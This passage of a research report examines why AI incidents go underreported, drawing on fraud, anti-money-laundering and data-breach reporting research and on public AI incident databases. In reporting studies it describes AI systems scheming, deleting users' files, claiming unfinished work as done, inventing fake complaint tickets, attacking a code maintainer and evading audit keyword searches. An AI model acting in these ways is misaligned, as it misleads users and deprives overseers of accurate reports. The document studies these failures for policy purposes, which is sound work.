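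The British figures are reassuring about bank transfers, where the payment is on record, but they are weaker evidence for harms that leave no such record. If a regulator paid $500 for every report of distress caused by a chatbot, it would have trouble telling real cases from invented ones. It would do better to offer things worth much more to a real victim than to a liar, such as a correction, an explanation or medical help.

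### What to offer people harmed by AI

People harmed by AI often have less reason to report than fraud victims. Many have lost no money, see no culprit and know of no office to call, so in the formula *p* × *B* is close to zero and *E* is high. They may feel just as much shame as fraud victims, particularly if they believed a chatbot's delusional claims or confided in it about sex or suicide. An employee who used a chatbot against company rules may also fear being disciplined.

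The most useful offer depends on the harm.

| Person harmed | What a report could bring | Where they would probably go first | Who could report for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer given false refund rules by an airline's chatbot | The refund | The airline | A consumer group |
| Applicant refused a loan by a faulty scoring model | A new decision by a person | The lender | A debt adviser or lawyer |
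| User whose chatbot reinforced a delusion | Clinical help and a reply from a person | The developer or a doctor | A relative or clinician |
| Person shown in a sexual deepfake | Removal of the images | The platform | A relative, or a school if the victim is a pupil |

Some offers would suit almost everyone. The developer could preserve the conversation or decision record as soon as a report arrives, for anyone who may later need it as evidence. The recipient could also say what it did with the report, even if it took no action. Generic replies like the ones Allan Brooks got from OpenAI would discourage most people from reporting again.

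The British evidence suggests putting the reporting form where people already go. A button inside the chatbot would take the least effort and could attach the relevant part of the conversation if the user agreed. The form should ask whether to send a copy to the regulator and give the user one reference number that both recipients recognise. It should also say whether the copy was sent, so that users don't just assume it was, as some bank customers did.

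But the developer should not control the only way to report an incident. People also need a public form that works without an account, because the person in a deepfake may never have used the system that made it. A rejected loan applicant who doesn't know that a model made the decision won't look for an AI incident office. An AI regulator would learn of such cases only if the agencies that already handle credit, housing or medical complaints forwarded copies of those complaints.

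It is less clear whether a person or a form should take the report. The Home Office's interviewees wanted to talk to someone and disliked automated forms with word limits. But Deevy and Beals cite research in which people were more willing to admit embarrassing behaviour on questionnaires they filled in themselves than to an interviewer. That research surveyed people about matters such as drug use, so the findings may not apply to complaints. The safest design is a short private form with the option of a call afterwards. The form could also use the forgiving wording that Deevy and Beals recommend, for instance by mentioning that many sensible people have come to trust a chatbot too much.

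### Reports by someone else

Fraud victims sometimes learn the truth from someone else, and so will some people harmed by AI. A person in the middle of a delusion has no reason to report it, but a partner or doctor may see the harm clearly. An intake form should let people report for someone else and ask how they know what happened, since a relative may not have seen the conversation. A doctor may need the patient's consent or have to leave out identifying details. Several people could also report the same event, so the regulator would need dates and product names to match the reports before counting them.

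Organisations can also report a pattern that no single victim would pursue. Certain British consumer groups can make a formal "super-complaint" about a whole market, and Which? made one about APP fraud in September 2016. The voluntary refund code followed in 2019 and mandatory refunds in 2024. Similarly, a debt charity that saw the same lender refuse dozens of similar applicants could report the lender's scoring model, even if each applicant thought the refusal was bad luck.

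Developers could also run the trials that fraud researchers lack. Suppose a company randomly gives half of its users a visible report button and leaves the other half with the existing help page. With millions of users in each half, exposure and the harm rate should be almost equal, so any large difference in genuine reports must come from the reporting rate. If the first half sends 150 genuine reports and the second sends 60, the button makes people 2.5 times as likely to report. The company can calculate this without knowing how many users were harmed. Reviewers could check each report against the conversation, without knowing which half it came from, and see whether the button also attracted more false or trivial reports.

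## Why institutions report too little or too much: theory and records

A complaint sent through a chatbot's report button goes only to the developer. The developer then chooses whether to tell a regulator, and that choice depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Banks have faced the same choice over money laundering for decades. Critics mostly accuse them of reporting too much, but AI companies have stronger reasons to report too little.

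### How banks came to cry wolf

American banks file two kinds of report on their customers. They must file a currency transaction report for any cash transaction over $10,000. Launderers know the rule and split large deposits into small ones, so since 1996 banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything they consider suspicious. The term "suspicious" is deliberately vague, so that launderers can't learn exactly what to avoid. Almost every country now imposes a similar duty on its banks.

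Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how such a duty can defeat itself:

1. A transfer is laundering with probability α. A bank that pays *m* to monitor it gets a signal, suspicious or not, which is right with probability δ.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, at a cost of *c*. A short report can't convey how suspicious the bank was, so the government learns only whether the bank filed.
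3. The government decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transfers.
4. If it finds laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank *F*. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

Take 10,000 transfers, 100 of them laundering, and a signal that is right 90% of the time.

| What the bank reports | Reports | Laundering among reported transfers | Laundering among unreported transfers |
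|---|---|---|---|
| Only suspicious transfers | 1,080 | 90 (1 in 12) | 10 (1 in 892) |
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 (1 in 100) | None left |
| Nothing | 0 | None | 100 (1 in 100) |

If the bank reports selectively, a reported transfer is about 74 times as likely to be laundering as an unreported one. If it reports every transfer, investigators learn no more than if it had reported none.

The bank will report even a transfer that looks innocent if

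β₀ × I₀ × *F* > *c*

Here β₀ is the chance that such a transfer is laundering after all (1 in 892 in the example), and I₀ is the chance that the government would uncover it. If filing costs $50 and I₀ is 5%, the bank starts reporting everything once the fine exceeds $892,000. Fines can also be too low. If monitoring costs $1 per transfer, the bank would rather risk any fine under about $14,000 than monitor at all, so only fines between about $14,000 and $892,000 produce useful reports.

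Takáts concludes from this that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder. If I₀ doubled to 10%, the upper limit would halve to $446,000. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, since they over-report when reporting is cheap. If software cut the cost of filing to $1, the bank would report everything at any fine above about $18,000. An AI company whose software drafts its incident reports could over-report for the same reason.

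The American record fits the model but is a weak test of it. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that receives the reports, increased its total fines for failures to file from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed. FinCEN worried that banks were filing more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But prosecutions started to fall before FinCEN levied any of these fines, although other fines were already rising. Prosecutors may also have turned to other cases after the September 2001 attacks.

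European data suggest the same. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared reports and convictions in the EU. Reports per person rose by almost 240% in the average country between 2006 and 2014. Countries with more reports had more convictions, though less than proportionally. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for fixed differences between countries and for the general rise over time. The extra reports may still have helped, because courts typically convicted only about one person per 300,000 inhabitants a year, and a real effect is easy to miss with numbers that small.

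*From (Possible) Detection to Action* (Nazzari, 2025) found that in Italy one report in 16 contributed relevant information to an ongoing criminal case and one in 99 led to a new investigation. These rates can't show that banks are reporting too much, because even an ideally selective bank in the example above is wrong in about 11 of every 12 reports. To judge that, we would need to know how much more likely a reported transfer is to be criminal than an unreported one, and neither figure covers unreported transfers.

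### Why AI companies may not write things down

A developer that reports an AI incident is accusing itself, whereas a bank that reports suspected fraud is accusing a customer. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives this as the main reason companies have not contributed to a shared record of AI incidents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping they would.

A plaintiff has to establish a harm to win damages, and a court can make a company hand over its own honest account of what its system did and why. That account could help the plaintiff's case, so the companies that best understand their failures have the most reason not to document them. McGregor points to March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while plaintiffs in about 2,000 similar lawsuits waited for the result. Many companies do keep what McGregor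 calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purpose without describing anything as a harm.

A small change to the bank's calculation covers both kinds of failure. An institution reports an event if

*q* × *F* > *c* + *L*

where *q* is the chance that the authority would otherwise find out, *F* the fine for hiding the event, *c* the cost of filing and *L* the expected cost of the lawsuits and bad publicity that a report would bring. When a bank reports a customer, *L* is close to zero, so even a small risk of a fine is enough to make it file. Now suppose that a report would add five percentage points to a developer's chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit. That makes *L* $500,000. With a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of discovery, silence costs only $100,000, so the developer stays silent. If it never writes the event down, *q* falls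 and silence becomes cheaper still.

The same institution can report both too much and too little. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, argues that banks file too many reports about their customers to protect themselves, but have a reason to conceal their own failures because regulators penalise them for disclosing them.

McGregor argues from experience and has no count of the records that companies chose not to make. The best evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from making records comes from data breaches. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed company security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), according to Baker (2022) in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*. Lawyers often run a company's response to a breach so that they can claim the investigators'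 findings are covered by attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential. The lawyers frequently told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who inside the company could see the conclusions. They also routinely refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. The interviews show that these practices are familiar but can't establish how often they occur.

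American courts have made such secrecy harder. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarises a note by two lawyers who list four cases since 2020, including one against Capital One, and advise companies to assume that privilege will not cover communications with a forensic firm. As a result, victims who sue can get more evidence, but companies have more reason to write less down.

### What a reporting duty does to the numbers

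Companies are more likely to disclose events when the law requires it, and this can distort a whole dataset. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* pools security incidents from many contributors. It defines an incident as any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a breach as an incident in which someone has confirmed that data got out.

| Finance and insurance | Incidents | Confirmed breaches | Share |
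|---|---|---|---|
| Large organisations (over 1,000 employees) | 52 | 50 | 96% |
| Small organisations | 365 | 358 | 98% |
| Size unknown | 3,392 | 892 | 26% |

In the first row, almost every known security incident at a large financial firm ends in a breach, probably because these firms have to disclose breaches but deal with most lesser incidents privately. If they had 50 breaches and 1,000 lesser incidents, and outsiders learned of every breach but only one in 500 of the lesser incidents, the row would look exactly as it does.

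Verizon does not give this explanation, and part of the pattern comes from its own rules, which normally exclude incidents with too little detail but make an exception for confirmed breaches. Small firms have an equally high share, so whatever causes the pattern is not specific to large firms.

The effect of a reporting duty is clearer in government data. Insiders played a part in 44% of breaches in public administration, compared with 5% in manufacturing and 1% in retail. Many of the government insider breaches were letters and emails sent to the wrong person. Verizon points out that public bodies often have to report more types of incident, and in more detail, than private companies do. This could help explain the gap, though civil servants may also be unusually careless. Verizon also gets its government data from fewer contributors, so a few of them can sway the result.

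An AI law that covered only deaths and serious injuries would, like the breach rules, make incidents look rare and nearly always disastrous. The developer with the best detection might then look like the most dangerous one.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim use seven dimensions to describe any reporting system. The table applies them to the banks' reports and to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the American programme that AI proposals most often copy. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence in this section.

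| Dimension | Suspicious activity reports | ASRS | A reasonable choice for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Catching criminals | Safety learning | Separate channels for learning and accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Banks to a government agency | Aviation staff to NASA | Developers, staff and users each have a route |
| Type of incident | Suspected crime | Safety | Safety, security and rights, labelled separately |
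| Level of harm | Suspicion is enough | Mostly hazards and near misses | Serious harm mandatory, near misses voluntary |
| Enforcement | Mandatory, with fines | Voluntary | Both |
| Anonymity | The agency knows the bank | NASA removes names | Companies named, individuals protected |
| What follows | Possible criminal investigation | Shared lessons, rarely penalties | Audits after mandatory reports, shared lessons after voluntary ones |

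McGregor would narrow the third row and have governments start with security incidents. Governments already collect data on software vulnerabilities, and companies resist that less. Starting there may be easiest, but it would leave out cases like that of Allan Brooks, whose chatbot nobody had hacked.

### Making it safer to report

Confidentiality and immunity work by lowering *L*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish pilots, so NASA, which can't, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for it. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA may not use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received over two million reports since 1975.

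The same design did much worse on the railways. NASA also runs a confidential system for rail staff, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute part of the aviation system's success to the regulator involving the industry in the design from early on. But even a well-liked system would not remove McGregor's problem. ASRS mainly protects people from the regulator, and an AI regulator's promise not to fine a developer would not stop a bereaved family from suing.

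A new legal privilege could address lawsuits directly. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege that companies could not waive. It would protect a company's response to a cyber incident but not the security measures it had in place beforehand. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* also urges Congress to protect investigations after a breach. Both are proposals, so there are no results to judge them by.

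The line between before and after would be hard to draw for AI. Developers use what they learn from one model's failure to test the next model, so a company might claim privilege over a danger it knew about before it released the second model. People harmed by the second model would lose the evidence they most needed. McGregor suggests that company lawyers could instead turn incidents into engineering requirements without creating new liability. This needs no change in the law, but other developers and the public would learn nothing from it.

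### Making it riskier to stay silent

Whistleblower awards raise *q*, the chance of discovery. The US securities regulator, for instance, pays informants a share of the penalties that their tips lead to. If an award raised *q* from 10% to 60%, silence would cost the developer in the example $600,000, and reporting would become cheaper. Awards can also reveal events that a company chose not to record, because its staff remember them. Nobody seems to have tested awards for AI incidents, so this argument is theoretical, and Wei and Heim leave whistleblowing out of their review. By Takáts's logic, a regulator that introduced awards should also lower its fines, or developers might start reporting everything.

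The evidence on mandatory reporting is better. According to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring American companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole also had 13% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. A careless definition of an AI incident could leave a similar loophole. Carmakers also exploited vague rules about which safety documents they had to hand over, and in one case denied a defect for which they later recalled the cars.

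A fine can also be too small to deter institutions, even in an industry known for overreporting. RUSI cites a 2022 survey in which 79% of senior compliance staff said they regularly chose to incur money-laundering fines.

Audits are the remedy with the best evidence against both underreporting and overreporting. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential Italian data to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks and other banks. Inspections led banks to report more, particularly when the authority followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. One plausible reason is that an inspector who reads a bank's files can object to padded reports as well as missing ones, while the fine in Takáts's model applies only to missing ones. But an audit can't find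 much at a company that keeps no records, so companies required to report AI incidents should also be required to keep records.

### Three channels instead of one

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining three kinds of report under a common minimum standard. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals and organisations could volunteer others, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could report through a simple channel of their own. The paper also proposes an independent board to investigate serious incidents, like those that investigate transport accidents.

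Dixon and Frase argue for the hybrid because each channel has weaknesses on its own. Voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Public AI databases contain only what outsiders happen to notice. Mandatory reports cover only the events and companies that the law names. Their argument is based on comparing industries, which is weaker evidence than a trial.

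The reporting of collisions between aircraft and wildlife suggests how much extra channels can add. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of such collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the aviation regulator. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. The reporting rate for AI incidents is unlikely to come close to 91%, because a biased loan decision is much harder to recognise than a bird in an engine.

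Extra channels also make developers more honest in their mandatory reports. A developer that knows its users and staff can go to the regulator separately faces a higher *q* for every event it hides. But few users will contact a regulator unprompted. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency.

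### The developer's log

An AI developer, unlike a fraud victim, has a log of what happened. Logs can reveal a great deal, though they may not free AI reporting from the problems of fraud data. A single disclosure by a developer can cover more cases than all the news stories in the AI Incident Database combined. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matching entries described two such conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the 2025 total came from three composite entries, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

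But banks keep logs too. A bank can list every payment a customer made without knowing which ones a criminal tricked the customer into making. Similarly, a chat log contains what the chatbot wrote but often not what the user did next. If someone runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer, the developer has no log. Logs are also only useful if somebody searches them, and a company worried about lawsuits may prefer not to. Even when a company has the conversation, it may not act on it, as Allan Brooks found.

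The log affects what a regulator can demand more than what a developer will volunteer. Takáts notes that fixed rules, such as the requirement to report cash transactions over $10,000, are easy to enforce because an inspector can check the transaction afterwards. Nobody can later reconstruct how suspicious a bank clerk should have been. An AI regulator could also set a fixed rule, requiring each large developer to run the same search on a random sample of its conversations every quarter and report the number of matches and the total number of conversations. An auditor could repeat the search on the same sample.

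Such a count identifies no particular victim, so it would expose the developer to fewer lawsuits than a written account of one injury. It also can't swamp the regulator, which would receive a few numbers rather than thousands of alerts. But a developer that knew the search terms could train its chatbot to avoid those phrases without making it any safer, much as launderers found a way around the cash rule. The regulator would need to change the search regularly, keep part of it secret and have people read some of the conversations the search missed. Developers would also have to keep the sampled conversations until the audit was over, even if users had asked them to delete their data.

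## What public AI incident databases capture

Few outsiders can search a developer's logs, so most research on AI incidents relies on what journalists have published. The two largest public collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). In mid-2026 AIID held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Both probably draw on much the same news, so the difference in size comes largely from how they collect reports and count incidents.

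### Volunteers and language models

By mid-2026 AIID had received 5,866 submissions from volunteers. Of these, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932, or about 40 each on average. But Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports while most had submitted one, and that the top submitters were current or former editors of the database. Most contributors come across stories in their ordinary reading, so the collection reflects what a small group of people read.

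An editor then decides whether the story describes an incident, and nobody has to prove the alleged harm. Editors attach later coverage to the same incident, and a single incident may have from one to 58 reports.

The volunteers' time may limit how fast the database grows. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 721 incidents in it in August 2024, and Richards and colleagues found 962 in March 2025. That is about 33 new incidents a month, and the rate stayed almost the same until mid-2026, even though ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 300 million to about 850 million over the course of 2025. The steady growth therefore seems to reflect editors' hours more than the amount of harm. The database also took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to a limitation in data collection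 rather than a real decline in incidents.

AIM has no volunteers. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same event. Around 1,000 clusters a day concern AI. Language models turn these into somewhere between 10 and 30 entries (the OECD gives both figures) in four steps:

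1. A small model discards clusters that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard, and a larger model checks the rest.
2. A model classifies each article separately, and the event takes whichever label most of its articles received.
3. A model writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
4. The system compares the summary with the ten most similar entries already in AIM, and a model decides whether to merge them.

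The second step can hide harm. Suppose one newspaper reports that a chatbot injured someone, and two others discuss what such chatbots might do next. If the model labels those two articles as hazards, the whole event becomes a hazard and is left out of incident counts. The third step happens when the entry is first added, so a later correction may never appear in the summary.

The OECD acknowledges that articles published after AIM's four-day window are likely to become a separate event, although the fourth step should catch some of them. A death reported in March, a lawsuit over it in June and a settlement the next January could therefore produce three entries. Coverage of Allan Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably have started a second entry on his case.

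AIM also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models. The OECD began reclassifying the earlier entries with language models too. Until it finishes, differences between 2023 and 2025 may partly reflect the change of classifier.

### Which incidents get in

In 2025 an AI weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of AI incidents involving children. The incident was very easy to report because it happened at one time and place, police were present, an AI system had clearly raised the alarm, and the victim was one identifiable, English-speaking teenager.

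When a child comes to depend on a companion chatbot over a year, the harm has no date, and to the parents it may look like ordinary phone use. Only the chatbot company has a full record. Jiao and colleagues describe such harms as structurally underreported because they build up in private and rarely produce an event that anyone could report. They usually become visible only if they end in catastrophe. In 2024, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a chatbot on Character.AI, and Jiao and colleagues record the harm as loss of life.

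*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a further problem, which is how to record slow harm to many people at once. In one case, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. AIID's editors could not establish when the faulty part of the system came into use, or when the harm to these families could be said to have ended. They also had to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family. With a single entry, the scandal would add no more to a count of entries than the bag of chips incident.

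The databases miss many harms to workers that fall between these extremes. Ledford judged that only 57 of AIID's 721 incidents directly concerned AI's effects on labour, and six of those were about software that sets employees' shifts. AIM listed workers as affected in 600 American entries from January 2023 to August 2024, but 35% of those described future threats, compared with 25% in the database as a whole. In arts and entertainment the share was 70%. Ledford suspects that AIM over-represents this sector because the Hollywood strikes brought heavy coverage of AI. News outlets are much less likely to report on a shop assistant whose shifts change every week.

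Even a recorded harm can be hard to find. Some journalists covered Amazon's recruiting tool, which had ranked female applicants lower, as a story about biased data, and others as one about the technology's promise. When Ledford searched AIID for "compensation", only 11 of the 33 incidents returned were about labour. Keyword counts of harm to workers depend partly on how reporters framed the story.

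### When one entry changes the count

Mengesha and colleagues found a very large increase in AIID's count of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. The count relied on a language model's estimates of how many conversations each matching entry described. They also searched AIM.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: estimated harmful conversations | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
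| AIID: entries about one person | 2 | 6 |
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM: distinct cases involving individuals | 1 | 3 |

The second row rises at least 5,000-fold, almost entirely because of two entries. One uses OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other is based on an assessment, covering several platforms, of chatbot characters whose creators seem to have designed them to promote suicide, self-harm and other harms. The other ten entries together account for only about 14 to 25 conversations, judging by the last digits of the range. Three of those ten are reports of safety tests in which researchers deliberately drew out harmful replies.

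The OpenAI entry also differs from the rest in that it measures users in distress. Some of them will have got a good reply, so estimating the number of harmful conversations from it requires guesswork. This helps explain why the top of the range is eleven times the bottom.

AIM has the opposite problem. Its 77 matches for 2025 shrank to three cases after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about chatbots and suicide. Many of the matches were reports of deaths or of the lawsuits that followed, as expected from a four-day window.

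Individual cases tripled in both databases, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the numbers are tiny and the databases share many sources. Researchers who publish such counts should at least separate individual cases from safety tests and composite entries, so that readers can see which kind has grown.

### Trends and rankings

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports in AIM into 14 themes and finds that, over time, some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. A theme's share can fall even while its incidents become more frequent. If privacy accounted for 200 of 1,000 entries one year and 300 of 3,000 the next, its share would fall from 20% to 10% even though there were 100 more privacy entries.

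Journalists' interests also change. Chen and colleagues found that robots and self-driving cars dominated AIID's reports from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then fell sharply, and attention shifted to topics such as predictive policing and, after the release of ChatGPT, to generative AI. According to TIME, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022. The fall in discrimination reports is poor evidence that discrimination has become rarer, because it is hard for any one victim to recognise and reporters had other topics to cover, such as deepfake scams and chatbot delusions.

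Rankings of harms have the same weakness. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM. The most common specific harm was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. They warn that these figures describe public reports, not how often children suffer each harm. Compulsive use could be more common than sexualisation but reported less, because it is seldom a discrete event with obvious victims, as fake nude pictures circulating in a school are.

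The study's main conclusion is that testing AI models before release can't anticipate the harms most often documented for children. Individual cases are the best support for this. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard that depended on its user being a child could have protected them.

Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 incidents to the way people deployed, governed or used a system, and 196 to technical failures of the model. These totals have limited value because the researchers gave each incident only one cause, the one closest to the harm, and because a journalist can usually see how, for example, a school used a product but not why the model failed. The two coders' agreement on causes was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers treat these findings as provisional.

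### Checking the news against other records

Fraud researchers learned much about missing complaints by taking a list of known victims and looking for them in a second record. Two studies from 2026 make similar comparisons for AI. One looks in companies' own filings for incidents reported in the news, and the other looks for incidents that never reached the news.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC Repository into a list of 9,001 incidents. For 1,901 of these, a company involved had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both before and after the event. Those reports must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers checked whether the reports mentioned the type of risk that had caused the harm.

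In half of the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before or after the incident. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk. Investors have reason to care about a chatbot that could lead to lawsuits, but they may not lose any money when a foreign news site loses readers.

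Companies have since disclosed more. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the company's disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Much of this drop seems to come from broader wording, since a general warning that a company's AI may make mistakes covers many incidents. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its disclosures to refer specifically to what had happened.

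The weakness is in the list of known incidents, which contains only events that somebody had publicised, whereas customer databases name everyone who paid a fraudulent company. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the list over-represents large English-speaking companies, and five of these companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The 50% figure therefore can't be applied to AI incidents in general.

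A more reliable result is that companies themselves had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Companies probably announced few incidents that the press then ignored, so the share of all incidents that they reported is probably even lower. This does not show that they broke the law, because they had to disclose only what mattered to investors.

The other study, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), tests what news-based databases miss. It searched the social network X for screenshots and shared chat logs that showed AI systems scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer did not intend) or behaving in related ways, such as ignoring a direct instruction.

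| Stage | Posts or incidents |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Left after a language model's first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts with clear evidence of the behaviour | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

All 698 incidents came from five months, October 2025 to March 2026, and AIID had recorded only a small fraction of them. One type of event on one website had produced almost half as many incidents as AIID had gathered in its history. Most of the 698 were unlikely to make the news. In a typical case, a coding assistant deleted someone's files or claimed to have finished work it had not done.

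The evidence for each incident is thinner than AIID would normally have. A language model scored the posts from 0 to 9, and 516 of the 698 incidents got a 5, the lowest score that counted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some screenshots may be fake and that some apparent scheming may be ordinary malfunction. The one incident that scored 8 is well documented. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected the code.

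Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about AI misbehaviour therefore can't fully explain the increase. But companies released several new AI agents during those months, so more people were presumably giving AI access to their files and email. Users may also have become better at documenting what went wrong. The researchers concede that they have no count of the occasions on which an AI system could have misbehaved, and without one they can't tell whether the systems became worse.

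They also point out that X has many technology professionals and that employees may not be free to post their employer's chat logs. Incidents found by searching X are selected by people who work with AI and like to post about it, rather than by journalists. X is a useful second source because its bias differs from that of news coverage, but mistakes that a nurse noticed in an AI system would probably appear in neither.

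### What the records are good for

A collection of AI incidents can be useful even when no one knows what share of all incidents it includes, just as an investigator can build a case from fraud complaints without knowing what share of victims complained. The OECD's *AI Incidents* presents media reports only as a starting point, since many incidents never become public.

One use of public incident databases is to find kinds of failure that nobody was looking for. A chatbot misled Allan Brooks about human review, and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently did the same to another user. According to a post that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, Grok spent months inventing ticket numbers, review queues and waiting times for a user who had suggested edits to the company's online encyclopedia. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they show that it isn't limited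 to one company. Such failures may also lower incident counts, because a user who believes that a chatbot has passed on a complaint has little reason to make one. A regulator could test other chatbots for the same fault without waiting for better statistics.

How much a single case can teach depends on who investigated it. News stories rarely explain why a system failed. Richards and colleagues cite one exception, the first death of a pedestrian in a crash with a self-driving car. Transport regulators published their investigations, and a researcher used these and other reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Developers seldom supply such detail. AIID began to label companies' public responses in 2023, and by March 2025 only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had a labelled response.

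Richards and colleagues therefore defend the database as a record of how companies and lawmakers react to harm. Deepfakes by unknown people prompted the strongest demands for new laws, while many incidents at large technology companies drew little or no formal response. These patterns are suggestive, but only 48 of the 962 incidents had a response to study, and those, like the rest, were incidents the press had chosen to cover.

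The databases can also provide a lower bound on harm. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types. This is plausible for broad totals. For a narrow question, a reliable lower bound requires counting only distinct cases that someone has checked, and the OECD does not verify the articles in AIM.

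The minimum that these databases establish can also be extremely low. AIID recorded two harmful conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, while Mengesha and colleagues estimated 2.4 million from OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use. Even if that estimate is wrong by a wide margin, AIID's count is almost useless as a guide to scale. One verified case is enough to refute a company's claim that its product has never harmed anyone. But a hospital that searches both databases for a diagnostic system and finds nothing has learned very little about whether the system is safe.

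## The first mandatory reports of AI incidents: laws and cases

Public databases depend on a journalist hearing about an incident, but a law can require the developer to report it directly. The European Union and California already have such laws for the most powerful AI models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The first serious test of such laws came in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from several companies broke into other organisations' computers or acted on live websites during tests. The public learned about nearly all of these events from the companies, the victims or the press.

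### What the laws require

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No required publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | No required publication |
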